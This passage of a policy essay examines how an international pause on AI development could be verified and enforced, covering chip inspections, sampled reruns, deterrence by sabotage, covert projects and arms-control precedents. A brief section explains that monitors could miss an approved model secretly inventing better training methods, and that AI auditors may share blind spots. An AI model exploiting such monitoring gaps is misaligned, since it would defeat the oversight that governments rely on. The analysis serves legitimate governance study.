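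The AI Futures Project's figure is reasonable for the hardware, but the full cost could be several times higher. To let auditors repeat a calculation exactly, a data centre has to run its software in a reproducible way. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this slows its work by about 5%, although DeepSeek reports very little slowdown. Losing 5% of a $10 billion data centre's output would be like losing $500 million of equipment.

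The political obstacles look worse than the technical ones. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's writers give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening and, if it does, a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. The writers present Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast, but by their figures, its provisions for a collapse would matter in about half the cases where it is adopted.

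### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of enforcement that needs no treaty. They argued that a state would see a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival. It could sabotage the project, first by hacking it and, if that failed, by striking data centres. If every state expected this response, none would have much reason to make the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

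This has the advantage of applying to states that would never sign a treaty. Carlsmith adds that it could grow out of existing rivalries without much deliberate coordination. But the arrangement looks "dangerously unstable" to him, partly because it works only while countries can't defend their projects against sabotage.

States would also have to know when a rival had broken the limits. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a data centre that has begun recursive self-improvement may look like one that serves customers. Suppose a country watches 100 foreign data centres, one of which is running a forbidden project. Its spies would have a 90% chance of recognising that one and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they would raise about five false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so if the country struck every site they suspected, most strikes would hit the wrong target.

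Waiting for better evidence before striking a rival would be risky if the rival were improving quickly, as in Fearon's model of preventive war. But if the rival had nuclear weapons, a strike could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Sabotage also does little to stop self-improvement that needs few chips. An attacker can destroy a data centre, but the researchers still know what they learned, and copies of the model may survive elsewhere.

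Both negotiated plans are still backed by force, through the Protective Actions in MIRI's plan and the switches in Plan A. Carlsmith thinks the threat of attack may be necessary to make an agreement credible. Inspections would make that threat less dangerous, because a government could check its suspicions before acting on them.

### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres are doing only what their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could immediately start using the simplest methods (visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras) if governments let them in. These checks would show whether chips had left a building, but not what they were computing.

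Checking what the chips do requires more equipment. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one possible system. Devices on the network cables record the data that enters and leaves the machines. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The owner keeps the data and gives the auditor the hashes. Later the auditor picks some records at random, and a separate, secure computer reruns that work to check the results.

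Auditors would need to check only a small sample of jobs. If an owner hid 300 forbidden jobs among the permitted ones and the auditor reran a random 1% of all jobs, the chance of missing all 300 would be only 5%. With 1,000 forbidden jobs, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 23,000.

Rerunning a job proves that the owner reported it correctly, but the auditor still has to decide whether the job was allowed. Auditors could avoid the problem that Rice's theorem poses for automatic tests by permitting only programs and models on an approved list. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the total amount of computing used in training reveals little about whether a developer followed the rules.

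Another approach is to make training impractical on chips meant to serve customers by limiting how fast they can send data. Machines that train a model together must exchange large updates, while a machine that answers questions sends mostly text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day. But developers can compress the updates and send them less often. One rough calculation suggests that training might then be only about ten times slower, though nobody has tested this with thousands of racks.

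| Method | What it could show | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Works now, with access |
| Satellite images and power records | Whether a large undeclared data centre exists | Works now for the largest sites |
| Taps on outside connections, with sampled reruns | Whether declared work matches what the chips did | Probably feasible soon; no complete system in use |
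| Slower connections between racks | Whether chips can take part in large training runs | Untested at frontier scale |
| Wiping a machine's memory | Whether it is storing a secretly trained model | In an early test, a wipe took about a day and missed over 100 terabytes |
| Secure controls built into chips | Where a chip is and what it may do | Two to five years for versions that resist governments |
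| Cryptographic proofs that hide the model | Whether an approved program produced a result | About a million times slower than the original work in a small test |
| Reading what existing models are working on | Whether AI is doing forbidden research | Companies monitor their own models; no tested method between rival states |

The last row of the table matters most for recursive self-improvement, because every other method could work perfectly while an approved model used approved chips to invent better training methods. An auditor could catch this only by reading the model's output or by having another AI read it, and using another AI again raises the risk that the two systems share blind spots.

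### Hidden projects and better algorithms

A developer might avoid large data centres by linking small clusters over the internet, but so far this has worked only on a small scale. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised training run at about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run.

A government with a hidden stock of chips is more worrying. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a covert project with 1.5% of existing computing would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Carlsmith's figures suggest less time. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with 10% of a leading developer's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, one with 1.5% in about four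 years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

The two estimates differ partly because a project that catches up with a paused leader has not yet built a superintelligence. In Plan A, the legal developers also keep advancing, mainly by adding chips, and the two governments hold back new algorithms that a hidden project could copy. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But AI systems that do research could speed up progress again, so a government would be unwise to count on ten years.

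Better algorithms would also make any fixed threshold less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. To give the same protection, the treaty's limits would have to fall by a factor of 27. The limit of 16 H100s would become less than one, and inspectors would have to look for single computers.

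This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Carlsmith thinks a government serious about such a ban could enforce it fairly effectively at home, as governments already do with some research on biological and chemical weapons. Checking a rival country's research would be much harder. To be confident that no small team was working in secret, inspectors would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. He concludes that a pause of a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, is realistic, but doubts that governments could enforce one for decades.

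Astral Codex Ten rejects the charge that regulating chips would create a surveillance state. The reply is convincing for chips alone, because rules about industrial hardware would hardly affect most people. The charge is much stronger against a ban on research, which would require officials to know what scientists were thinking about and whom they told.

### Published models and countries that refuse

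A treaty cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using these models. Their proposed limit on further training would prevent only large changes to the weights, and only if enforcers could find the chips used for the training. Owners could still give the models better tools and memories. A treaty could ban new releases, but each year before the ban took effect would leave more capable models in circulation.

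Some governments may also refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could use that time to pressure the others. MIRI's draft would deny chips and chip-making equipment to non-members, while members could keep using AI under inspection. Plan A would offer other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

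These incentives should work on most countries, because few can make advanced chips themselves. China can, so a treaty without it would have little chance of working. A smaller nuclear-armed state that had already acquired enough chips would also be hard to stop, since it could resist sanctions and threaten retaliation against an attack.

### A missile treaty and a germ-weapons treaty

Arms control has worked best when inspectors had something large to count. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could visit sites, watch the gates of former missile factories around the clock, and weigh or x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

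The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. The same laboratories could make vaccines or weapons, so outsiders could tell little about their purpose from the buildings. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

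Large data centres resemble missile factories in this respect, and AI research resembles the laboratories. But limits on chips would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. The INF Treaty banned every missile in its class, whereas most chips would stay in use and inspectors would have to check what those chips were being used for. The treaty also lasted only until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

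The comparison with germ weapons may be slightly too pessimistic. A biological programme can do a lot with ordinary laboratory equipment, but AI researchers still need many specialised chips to test their best ideas. As long as they do, inspectors who control the chips can slow research they can't see.
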